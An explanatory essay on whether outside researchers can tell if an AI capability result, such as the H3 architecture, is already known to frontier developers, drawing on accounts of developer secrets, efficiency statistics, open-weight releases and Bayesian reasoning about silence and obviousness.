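# Who knows whether an AI result is new to the frontier? Outside researchers, developers' secrets and confidential consultation

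## What does it mean for a result to be new to the frontier?

Some AI research makes systems more capable even though its authors had a different aim, often to make the systems safer. Whether publishing such research speeds up development of the most advanced systems depends partly on what the companies that build them already know, and those companies keep much of that secret. An outside researcher can search the literature to see whether anyone has described a technique before, but can't learn that way whether OpenAI or Google is already using it privately in its own models.

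### The H3 case

AI safety researchers faced a concrete case of this problem with H3, a language-model architecture from Stanford University and the University at Buffalo. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) proposed H3 as a partial replacement for attention, the central operation in the Transformer design that almost all large language models use.

A Transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and attention compares each token with every earlier one. This is a good way to fetch a detail from far back in a text, and an expensive one, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. State space models, which come from signal processing, do without the comparisons. They carry a running summary of fixed size, the state x, and update it with each new token u:

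xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

The matrices A and B determine how much of the old state is kept and how much of the new token is added. The amount of computation grows only a little faster than the length of the text. In 2022 this saved little time in practice because state space models used graphics processors inefficiently. They were also clearly worse than Transformers at language.

To find the reason, Fu and colleagues tested models on two toy tasks from interpretability research, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. Researchers at Anthropic had argued that the ability to do such tasks accounts for most of a Transformer's in-context learning, its ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt alone. In one task, associative recall, the model reads a string of paired keys and values such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then the key "a", and has to produce "2". Small models with attention got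 this right every time, while two existing state space models were right 20% and 27% of the time on strings of 40 tokens, according to *H3*, a plain-language account of the work by Fu, Dao and colleagues (2023).

The failures pointed to two missing abilities: holding on to a particular token, and comparing it with later ones. The H3 layer supplies both. It turns the input into three signals, Q, K and V, and computes

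Q ⊙ Diag(Shift(K) ⊙ V)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and Shift and Diag are two state space models with different matrices. Shift stores the previous token, so that the "a" is still available when the model reaches "2". The first multiplication lets "2" through because "a" came before it. Diag then holds "2" for the rest of the string, and the multiplication by Q releases it when "a" turns up again. With this layer the score on associative recall rose to 99%.

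The improvement carried over to ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained several models of about 125 million parameters on the same data and measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. The two older state space models scored 24.9 and 24.0, H3 scored 21.0 and a Transformer scored 20.6. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest beat the Transformer with a score of 19.6. Scaled up to 2.7 billion parameters, the hybrid still beat a public Transformer of equal size. The 1.3-billion-parameter version generated text up to 2.4 times faster than its Transformer counterpart. Fu and colleagues released the code and the weights.

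Two details affect how much anyone could have learned from these results. When Fu and colleagues added two attention layers to one of the older state space models, it scored 19.8, so the part of the design that came from interpretability contributed little to the hybrid's win over the Transformer. The larger tests made comparisons with GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, which anyone could download. These tests could not include whatever OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were training privately at the time.

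Safety researchers worried all the same. Many of them do interpretability research in the hope that understanding a network's inner workings will help people catch dangerous behaviour before it does damage. The same understanding might help engineers build stronger networks, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks safety work needs more time than it is likely to get. This worry was mostly theoretical until the H3 paper, which credited interpretability research as the source of its idea.

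The usual reply was that clever architectures seldom remain useful when scaled up to very large models. Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, had made that reply himself. He later read the paper on Mamba, a successor to H3 that matched Transformers trained with the same amount of computation, and wrote that his argument "feels substantially weaker now", though he didn't know whether Mamba was a big deal. He thought this line of work was the best evidence so far that interpretability has such side effects, but he doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, because studying models on toy tasks is an old idea. Fu and colleagues themselves trace associative recall, one such task, to a 2016 paper on neural memory.

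Nearly all the evidence since then is about developers that publish their models. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a post on the website of H3's co-author Tri Dao, traces H3's Shift component to Anthropic's work and describes its descendant, the short convolution, as a core part of most strong models in this family, although Mamba-3 itself does not use it. The hybrid recipe, which combines a few attention layers with many layers that need less computation, has also spread. Of the 27 layers that pass information between tokens in Moonshot's Kimi Linear, 20 use a lighter substitute for attention, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 puts three such layers before each full attention layer, as *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) records. Nvidia's Nemotron-3, one of the test models in *KVBuffer* (2026), uses Mamba-2 for its lighter layers. None of these models is H3, and a shared recipe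 does not prove descent, but anyone can examine how they work because they are published.

Outsiders cannot examine the strongest models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in the same way. In December 2022, one of these companies may already have had something better than H3, may have tried state space models and given up on them, or may have read the H3 paper and learned a lot from it. The public record is consistent with all three possibilities. Anthropic's own research inspired H3, but outsiders cannot tell whether its engineers had drawn the same lesson from that research before Stanford did.

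### New to whom?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of the day. An outside researcher is someone who does AI research without access to any frontier developer's unpublished methods. Examples include a Stanford professor, an independent safety researcher, and an engineer at a company whose models trail the best by a year. Such a company is a follower, and it may gain from a publication that contains nothing new to frontier developers. The capability side effect of a piece of safety work is whatever it contributes to making AI systems more capable.

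A result is new to the literature if no public source has described it. Outsiders can judge this kind of novelty, and there is good evidence that H3 was new in this sense. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted Fu and colleagues' paper on H3 for an oral presentation in 2023 and ranked it in the top quarter. According to the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), H3 was the first model to close most of the gap in language modelling between state space layers and attention.

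A result is new to a developer if that company does not know it. It is new to the frontier if no frontier developer knows it, whether or not anyone has published it.

Whether a result is new to the literature is a poor guide to whether it is new to the frontier. A company may have used a technique for years without disclosing it, so the first paper on the technique is not new to the frontier. Or a technique may have been published in a 2019 workshop paper that no one at any leading company read. That technique would still be new to the frontier, and a blog post that made it famous could have more effect than the original paper did.

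A technique may also be known to some frontier developers but not others. Suppose there are five, and one already has it. If that developer is in the lead, publication helps its four rivals catch up, but the best system doesn't improve, at least at first. If it is in fourth place, publication gives the technique to the leader. The result is not new to the frontier in either case, but the consequences differ, so an outsider would need to know which company has the technique as well as whether any does.

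### What counts as knowing a technique?

"Knows" can mean several things in these definitions. Someone on a developer's staff may have read the paper describing a technique, or had the same idea. The developer may have tested the technique at small scale, may use it in the models it offers to customers, or may have tried it and dropped it.

The history of the Chinese developer MiniMax suggests that these do not form a ranking with production at the top. At a technical keynote in July 2025, MiniMax (2025) presented M1, a model with 456 billion parameters that combined full attention, the standard kind, with linear attention, which takes less compute and is related to the state space approach. For its next model, M2, the company went back to using full attention throughout. When users asked why, MiniMax (2025) replied in October that efficient attention still had "some way to go before it can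 definitively beat full attention".

According to LMSYS (2025), hybrids of this kind performed about as well as full attention in MiniMax's small experiments, which gave little warning of their weakness in multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to connect clues from distant parts of a long document. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported that the attention designs MiniMax tried for M2 in order to use less compute did badly at this kind of reasoning. By May 2026 the company was announcing another form of attention that uses less compute, for M3.

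So even within one company, a good result at small scale did not mean the technique was fit for production. Whether a company uses a technique also doesn't show how much it knows about it. MiniMax's newest model in July 2025 used hybrid attention, and its newest model in November did not, although by then the company understood the technique better. Asking in November whether the newest model used hybrid attention would not have distinguished MiniMax from a company that had never heard of it.

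What a publication could still add depends on what the developer has already done with the idea. A developer that has only heard of an idea may learn from a paper that it works, which is often expensive to find out. H3, for example, came with trained models and fast code as well as a formula. A developer that dropped hybrids because they failed at multi-hop reasoning would learn little from another paper on their speed, but a lot from one that fixed the failure. A developer already using the technique in production might learn nothing from the same paper, or might find one useful refinement.

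### The inference

An outside researcher who has a result like H3, and who would rather not speed up the most advanced systems, is in the following position:

1. Publishing a technique speeds up the frontier only if the frontier lacks the technique.
2. Only the frontier developers know whether they lack it.
3. So an outside researcher cannot directly estimate this part of the harm from publishing.

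The first step gives only a necessary condition, because the technique must also work in very large models and someone must make the effort to adopt it. "Lacks" is ambiguous in the same ways as "knows". It could mean that no frontier developer has heard of the technique, or that the leading developer does not use it.

The second step concerns what companies currently know. It also holds in some form for safety work, where external teams "must guess what labs are doing internally", according to *On closed-door AI safety research*. How much undisclosed work labs have is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between kinds of technique.

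The conclusion covers only one part of the harm. Another part is help to followers, some of which outsiders can observe, as they can with Qwen and Kimi. The word "directly" also limits the conclusion. Fu and colleagues could measure how much faster their hybrid generated text than a Transformer, but they had no comparable measurement of what OpenAI had already tried. An outsider might still be able to make a decent guess from indirect evidence, or simply ask. Safety researchers disagree about how heavily the answer should weigh in the decision to publish.

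## How much do developers know that outsiders do not?

Nobody outside the frontier developers can count their secret methods, because a well-kept secret leaves no public trace. Outsiders have to rely on informed guesses, the few secrets that later came out, and indirect measurements.

### An estimate in months

Buck and Anders (2026) made the most explicit guess in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, published that May on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimated the value of inside information in months of foresight.

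Buck, who drafted the post, imagines being offered either a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know n months from now, or a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, with all the private information that normally comes with it. He asks how large n would have to be for him to value the two equally, if he cared only about learning things that help AI go well. His median guess is 2.5 months. The company staff he asked gave a similar median, but he did no proper survey and says he isn't very sure of the number.

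He arrived at it by thinking about three areas of knowledge. He thinks insiders' most important advantage is in safety work, where they know how companies train their models to behave well, what goes wrong, and what the companies do about it. For example, very little is public about how frontier developers do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values.

Developers also learn what new models can do before outsiders do. OpenAI finished the main training run of GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model. Buck thinks competition has since shortened such delays. Anthropic published evaluation results for its model Mythos one month after it began using the model internally.

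Algorithms and architecture, which include H3, rank lowest. Buck doubts that the companies have many big secrets here, because models anyone can download are not far behind the best closed ones. He also thinks such secrets would rarely matter for safety. No publicly known architectural change since GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, seems to him important for understanding alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

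Buck's estimate of 2.5 months does not measure how long techniques stay secret. A trick that cuts the cost of training by a third may teach nobody anything about alignment, so it would add almost nothing to the estimate. But an outside researcher with a result like H3 would want to know about that trick before publishing a similar one.

The number also depends on who is guessing. Buck talks to researchers at frontier developers all the time and hears rumours and, occasionally, what seem to be leaks of important commercial secrets. A doctoral student without those contacts would gain more from a job at OpenAI, so her n would be larger. But companies keep some projects secret even from most of their staff. Buck guesses that being a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outsider like him and the chief executive.

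Finally, the single figure of 2.5 months covers many pieces of information. Most of them could become public within weeks while a few important techniques stay secret for a year.

### The Chinchilla scaling laws

Buck and Anders list three algorithmic secrets that did matter. One was that more reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not by itself bring massive gains, which OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders did. Companies have little reason to publish negative results like this, so an outsider may spend a year on an approach that a developer has already abandoned. The other two secrets were successes, and both have approximate dates.

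The first concerns how to spend a training budget. Training a language model takes roughly

C = 6ND

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. With C fixed, a developer has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers recommended putting most of any increase into the model. With ten times the compute, N should grow about 5.5 times and D only 1.8 times. On 29 March 2022, DeepMind published new scaling laws, under which N and D should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test them it trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, which outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and DeepMind's own still larger Gopher.

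Buck and Anders write that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla laws before DeepMind published them, but don't say how they know this or how far ahead the two companies were.

Some circumstantial evidence supports this for OpenAI. *OpenAI: First insights into GPT-4 and the possible AI future* (The Decoder, 2021) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at an online meetup that he expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than GPT-3 but to need much more computing power. Under the equation above, if N hardly changes and C rises a lot, D must also rise a lot, and that is close to what DeepMind later recommended.

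The remark is weak evidence, though, because nobody recorded the event and the report relied on a summary that an attendee posted on the forum LessWrong and took down at Altman's request. Forum users did not agree on what he had said. In *GPT-3 not being trained on even one pass of its training dataset*, one user asks another whether Altman described GPT-4 as a GPT-3 variant with longer training, or whether that was an inference from the two remarks about size and compute.

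A week after DeepMind's paper came out, the LessWrong post *Is the scaling race finally on?* (2022) argued that OpenAI had very likely noticed a problem with its own scaling laws. It said that OpenAI had stopped building ever larger models, had put its compute into improving language models for commercial use, and had hinted that their successors would not be much larger. But the hint is probably Altman's remark again, so the post is hardly an independent source. Enormous models also cost more to run, which is a simpler reason for a company with paying customers to avoid them. For Anthropic, the only evidence is what Buck and Anders have said.

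Suppose the claim is true, and a university researcher had worked out the same laws in January 2022 but kept quiet to avoid speeding up the frontier. Her silence would have kept nothing from DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would have affected the other companies. According to the same post, several of them had spent part of their budgets on models that were too large and trained on too little text.

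The post also mentions a longer delay at DeepMind, which had Gopher by December 2020 but didn't announce it until a year later. Gopher was a model rather than a technique, but the delay shows that a company could publish a great deal and still withhold a major result for a year.

### Reinforcement learning before o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. Such a model writes out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before answering. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) also reported that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement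 learning and with more computation when answering.

Buck and Anders estimate that the discovery stayed secret for ten months. They count from November 2023, when OpenAI already had a project known as Q*, and treat Q* as the work that became o1. OpenAI's announcement gives no date for the discovery.

Other sources support a head start but do not give its length. Digital Trends describes Strawberry, the name by which the project later became known, as an internal code name that helped keep it secret during development. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* (2026) reports that when public chatbots were still miscounting the r's in "strawberry", researchers inside the companies could already see that the next generation would count them correctly.

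Much of the idea behind OpenAI's o1, code-named Strawberry, was already public. Digital Trends cites a Reuters report that Strawberry resembled the Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 Stanford method in which a model improves by training on data it generates. OpenAI had also published a paper on improving mathematical reasoning in May 2023, as Fortune (2024) noted when o1 came out. Outsiders did not know how well reinforcement learning on chains of thought would work at a scale few of them could afford to try.

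They learned that from the announcement, but not much more. OpenAI did not describe the algorithm in any detail. It also showed users only a summary of the model's chain of thought, citing "competitive advantage" among its reasons.

An outsider who discovered the same method in the spring of 2024 would have found the Stanford work in a literature search, which would have suggested that the idea was two years old, but would not have learned that one company had already made it work. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals had the method too.

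### The search for a "secret sauce"

These cases can't show how common secrets are, because they include only secrets that were later revealed. Another approach is to use statistics on model performance, since a developer with better methods than its rivals should have models that score higher for the same amount of training compute.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such an advantage in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main measure was the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated the equation

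ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

where y is a model's score and C its training compute, calculated with the formula 6ND. The period term captures improvement across the whole field. The developer term is the "secret sauce", a lasting advantage of one company's models over others with the same compute and a similar release date. Whatever is peculiar to a single model ends up in the residual.

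Dividing any of these effects by β and raising 10 to the result converts the effect into a multiple of compute. For example, the estimated effect of the latest period is 0.692 and β is 0.789, which gives 10^0.88, or about 7.5. A developer in the earliest period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in the latest period to get the same score.

Mertens and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a baseline of small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32% of the variation in performance and developer effects for 14%. Nearly half of the variation was specific to individual models.

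At the frontier, compute mattered far more. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance differences there to it. They compared the best model of the earliest period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the latest, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used roughly 5,000 times as much compute. On the scale of the equation, the score rose by 2.5:

| Source of the change | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
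| Progress across the field | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 |

The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. The last line is negative because GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's.

Methods mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell by a factor of 50, and company-specific advantages contributed about as much to this drop as progress across the field did. Company-specific advantages also contributed somewhat more to the improvement on a mathematics test.

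The data don't establish that frontier developers have few secrets worth knowing. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, including o1, because they had no figures for the compute such models use while reasoning, so their main analysis omits the best-documented secret of the period. When they added ten reasoning models back in, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, but by a smaller margin.

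The figures are also least reliable for the companies of most interest. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the compute used for their largest models, so Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis without those estimates, but this meant dropping large closed models from the sample. In the main analysis, OpenAI's estimated developer effect corresponds to about ten times the efficiency of a small developer, but the standard error is so large that the true advantage could be nil or several times larger than the estimate.

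Even an exact estimate of a company's efficiency could not show whether it knows a particular technique. The developer term combines everything that makes a company's models better for a given amount of compute, including data, fine-tuning and good engineering. OpenAI and Google could reach the same efficiency with quite different techniques. A company can also know a technique without getting any efficiency from it, if it tested the technique and dropped it, as MiniMax did with hybrid attention.

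The equation would attribute the gains from some secrets to the wrong source. If all the leading developers had independently found the same trick and none had published it, the equation would count much of the gain as progress across the field. Faster code for graphics processors, like the code that came with H3, lets a company do a larger training run on the same hardware. The formula 6ND counts operations regardless of how fast the hardware performs them, so the equation would attribute that improvement to compute. Even an outsider who accepted every number in the study couldn't tell from it whether Anthropic had tried state space models.

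### The lag of open-weight models

Buck thinks companies have few valuable technical secrets, mainly because open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are strong. He argues that if these models trail the best closed ones only slightly, open-weight developers can't be missing much, especially since they have less compute and worse data.

One can measure this lag by counting the months from when a closed model first reached some score to when an open-weight model matched it. This gives the lag in performance, which may be quite different from the lag in methods. A major reason is distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets a follower reproduce much of what the stronger model does without learning how its developer achieved it. Buck and Anders think that open-weight models have probably relied substantially on distillation, and they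 acknowledge that the performance lag therefore understates how far behind the algorithms are.

The measured lag also depends on when the count starts. Suppose a closed developer finds a better training method in January and releases a model that uses it in July. A follower trains on the model's answers and matches its score in October. Counted from the release, the lag is three months, but by then the closed developer has had the method for nine months, and the follower may still not have it.

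Followers' shortage of compute and data has the opposite effect, making the lag overstate their ignorance. A follower that knew every method its rivals used would still trail them if it had only a tenth of their compute. Without knowing how much each factor contributes, an outsider can't estimate from the lag what closed developers know.

### Tighter rules on publication

Outsiders once learned a great deal about frontier methods because companies published them. Google published the Transformer, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had become more restrictive about publishing. According to the summary of that report in *On closed-door AI safety research*, the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to convince several members of staff before they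 could publish. Former researchers said the company had become particularly wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini, Google's family of models, look bad.

When a paper appears after such an embargo, DeepMind has known its contents for at least half a year. An outsider who finds the same result during those months will see nothing about it in the literature.

Accounts from other companies mostly concern safety research, and they conflict. Calvin French-Owen wrote in his July 2025 reflections on OpenAI that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that most of its research on existential risk is published, though he acknowledged that his own experience might not be typical. Steven Adler, a former employee, met resistance when he wanted to publish work that drew attention to such risks. A senior researcher at Anthropic described staff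 as "generally very free to publish", but added that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

Developers probably guard cheaper ways to train models more closely than these accounts of safety work suggest, because publishing such methods mainly helps their rivals, whereas a company that publishes safety research can at least expect some credit for it.

Some results go unpublished for reasons other than secrecy. Researchers may lack the time to write a paper, or may think an engineering improvement is too small to deserve one. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally, which may help companies located near one another.

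### Would automated AI research widen the gap?

Buck and Anders expect the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term, because competition forces companies to release new models quickly. They think the trend could reverse once AI systems do much of the research for their successors. A company whose systems had given it a secure lead would feel less pressure to release them, and could keep using them to extend the lead. There might also be less gossip. And if research moved several times faster, a two-month delay would cover far more discoveries than it does today.

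Many researchers also expect companies to hold such systems back. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from frontier developers, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would publicly deploy models that meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep these models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on things like the company and government policy.

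The most common argument for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing such a model would help competitors. In 10 interviews, researchers pointed out that computing power is limited and that a company may get more out of it by running its own research than by serving customers. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries.

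The main argument on the other side, financial pressure, also came up in ten interviews. A startup founder said that the companies must raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue, which makes holding a model back expensive. A few researchers doubted that a company could keep its advantage even if it tried, since employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, not chosen at random, so the counts are better evidence of which arguments researchers find persuasive than of how likely each outcome is.

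Developers have used models internally before releasing them. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before releasing GPT-4, which fits Buck's figure of about seven months. In 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its next major model, Astra, had produced results on ten open mathematical problems (described by the commentator Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). OpenAI published the arguments, so mathematicians could check them without knowing how it had trained the model. If a model like this discovered a better way to train its successor, the company would have an obvious reason to keep it secret.

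Competition may do less to prevent secrecy than the argument about revenue suggests. A company that needs income has to sell access to its models, but it can do that without explaining how it made them, as OpenAI did with o1.

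## Can an outsider find out without asking?

A developer that keeps its methods secret still sells access to its models, hires people, and sometimes releases a model outright. An outside researcher with a result like H3 can search this public activity for signs that the developer already has the technique.

### Open-weight releases

The most direct evidence is a model that a frontier developer gives away. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) said that the company had trained them with its "most advanced pre-training and post-training techniques" and listed the main parts of the design. Both models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token. The larger model uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token. Both models alternate full attention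 with sparse attention, which compares a token with only some of the earlier ones. They also use a form of multi-query attention, which saves memory by letting parts of the attention mechanism share stored data, and rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode word order.

The gpt-oss release shows that OpenAI knew these four techniques by August 2025, but all four were already in the literature. According to Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, the architecture followed the trends in other leading open models. Raschka, in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, saw nothing novel at first glance. He guessed that companies end up with similar designs partly because staff move between them.

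The gpt-oss release is much less informative about techniques that are missing from it. Neither model contains state space layers like H3's, but OpenAI may still use such layers in the models it sells. Training methods, such as a new way of ordering the training data, are even harder to check, because the released files show the architecture but not how the parameters were trained. OpenAI mentioned a "high-compute RL stage" without describing the algorithm.

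### Prices, speeds and outputs

Outsiders can roughly estimate a closed model's size from its price and speed, because larger models cost more to run and generate text more slowly. The research organisation Epoch AI used both to estimate that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters, against a reported 1.8 trillion for the original GPT-4. GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens per second and cost $10 per million tokens, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Epoch guessed 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, partly because the model barely slowed down on texts of 100,000 tokens. Epoch called its estimates for closed models "rather uncertain".

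That last clue would interest someone working on H3, whose layers also keep their speed on long texts. But Epoch took it as a sign of a smaller model, and a memory-saving form of ordinary attention could have the same effect.

Price is even harder to interpret. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared large models whose sizes are public and found no simple relation between price and size. Operating costs, discounts and the seller's market position all affect what customers pay. Price trends across the industry don't identify techniques either. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but such a fall has many causes.

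Carefully chosen prompts can reveal somewhat more. A language model computes its scores for every possible next token from an internal list of d numbers, where d is the model's width, so the scores can vary in only about d independent ways, however many prompts one tries. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, collected enough scores to estimate d, then used the delay before a model's first token to estimate its depth and total size. On 32 open models, their width estimates were off by 23% on average. Their depth and size estimates were off by about 53% for models above 3 billion parameters. The method needs more than 200 billion tokens for models of this kind, which would cost about $2 million at GPT-4o's price.

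Even a perfect estimate of width and depth would not reveal what kind of layers a model has. The timing step assumes that they are Transformer layers, which is what an outsider with a rival to the Transformer would want to check. Similarly, *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) used the amount of well-known text that 21 closed models had memorised to put a lower bound on their sizes, such as 217 billion parameters for OpenAI's gpt-5.3-chat. The method could not determine whether any of them was a mixture of experts, one of the best-known techniques in the field.

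### Patents, staff and rumour

A patent application describes a particular technique in detail, which few other public documents do. But applications usually stay unpublished for 18 months, and publication reveals the method to rivals, so a developer that can keep a training technique inside its own data centres has little reason to file one. A patent also doesn't show that the company uses the technique.

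Job advertisements appear sooner but contain less information. If Google advertised for an engineer with experience of state space models, an outsider could infer that Google was interested in them, but not whether it had been using them for a year or was hiring someone to find out if they were worth using.

Former employees know more but seldom publish technical details. Calvin French-Owen's reflections on OpenAI, for example, help show how much of its safety research the company publishes, but that is a separate question from how it trains its models.

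*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, as writing that every frontier company regularly discovers ways to get more out of its compute. He estimates that most are worth a factor of about 1.2, some a factor of 2, and a very few a factor of 10. This is good evidence that developers have unpublished techniques, but Amodei doesn't name any.

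It isn't clear what Amodei was counting. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, calculated that Amodei's figures imply an efficiency gain of at least 3,000 times over seven years. Byrnes could account for a gain of perhaps 10 times since 2018 from changes to the core algorithm, leaving aside the Transformer and the 2022 correction to the scaling laws. Secret techniques could explain some of the difference, but Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it uses drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers get it back to 60%. The company might record an algorithmic gain of 1.5 times, although to an outsider it has only bought more chips. Byrnes adds that he has never trained a language model and feels odd correcting Amodei, who knows more about it than almost anyone.

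Rumours can be more specific than any of this and still be worthless. TechBriefly's *OpenMythos project claims Claude Mythos is a recurrent depth transformer* (April 2026) described a reconstruction of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a network that runs the same block of layers up to 16 times. The project included working code and an equation, so a reader could easily have mistaken it for a leak. But according to its disclaimer, *OpenMythos* rests "solely on publicly available research and speculation", and *Architecture verified, mythology intact* pointed out that Anthropic had published nothing about the architecture. A rumour is useful evidence only if it comes from someone who had access to the facts, and people who pass rumours on often don't know whether it does.

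### Silence and obviousness

Often an outsider finds no trace of a technique anywhere. It is tempting to conclude that no one has it, but Bayes' rule shows how little this silence means when developers publish little. Let K be the hypothesis that at least one frontier developer has the technique. In the form that uses odds, the rule is

odds of K after the evidence = odds of K before × P(evidence if K) / P(evidence if not K)

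Suppose the outsider starts with a 50% probability that a developer already has the technique, and that developers publish one in ten of their techniques of this kind. The chance of finding nothing from developers in the literature is 0.9 if a developer has the technique and 1 if none does. Finding nothing therefore lowers the odds from 1 to 0.9, and the probability from 50% to 47%. If developers published eight in ten, the same result would lower the probability to 17%.

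Obviousness is usually better evidence. An idea is obvious if a competent researcher working on the same problem would soon think of it. It may combine two published methods, or several university groups may have arrived at it independently. A company with hundreds of researchers working on that problem has probably thought of it too. Suppose 60% of the techniques developers have would seem obvious to an expert, compared with 20% of those they lack. Learning that an idea is obvious would then triple the odds that developers have it, from 0.9 to 2.7, which is a probability of 73%.

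These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of evidence doesn't depend much on them. Silence multiplies the odds by the share of techniques that developers keep secret, so when they keep nearly everything secret, silence hardly changes the odds, but obviousness can still change them a lot.

It is hard to judge how obvious a result is. After a year's work, a researcher's own result may seem more ingenious or more obvious to her than to others. One test is to describe the problem to a few colleagues, without the solution, and see how many suggest the same thing. An obvious idea may also be missing from the literature because many people, perhaps including developers, tried it and dropped it when it failed.

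### Techniques that pay off only at scale

An outsider also may not know whether the technique works at the frontier. Some techniques help models of any size, while others help large models a great deal but do nothing for small ones or make them worse. Josephson, writing as a guest for Epoch, called the first kind compute-independent and the second compute-dependent.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested the distinction on small versions of GPT-2. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, changing one thing at a time, and measured the compute-equivalent gain from each change. A gain of 2 means that the modified model reached the ordinary model's final loss, a measure of prediction error, in half as many steps. If a modified model never reached that loss, they compared how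 many steps each model took to reach the modified model's best loss.

| Change | Gain at 50M | Gain at 110M |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| RoPE | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three combined | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues had classed the first two as compute-dependent in advance, and both went from clearly harmful to roughly neutral as the model grew. The other three helped or did no harm at either size, although the combined gain fell by almost half.

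This evidence is suggestive at best. The two models differ in size by only a factor of about two, and neither compute-dependent technique scored above 1. Something is also wrong with the larger model's figures. At that size, sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the ordinary model (3.418 against 3.542), and multi-query attention did slightly better too, so by the measure's definition both should have scored at least 1. The measure also misses some benefits. FlashAttention, a faster way of running attention on graphics processors, cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes but scored exactly 1, because the number of steps stayed the same.

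Josephson's claim that compute-dependent techniques can bring gains of 10 to 50 times or more comes from earlier literature, chiefly on the Transformer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the Transformer case directly. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Transformers replaced, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 training budgets gave an early Transformer a 352-fold advantage.

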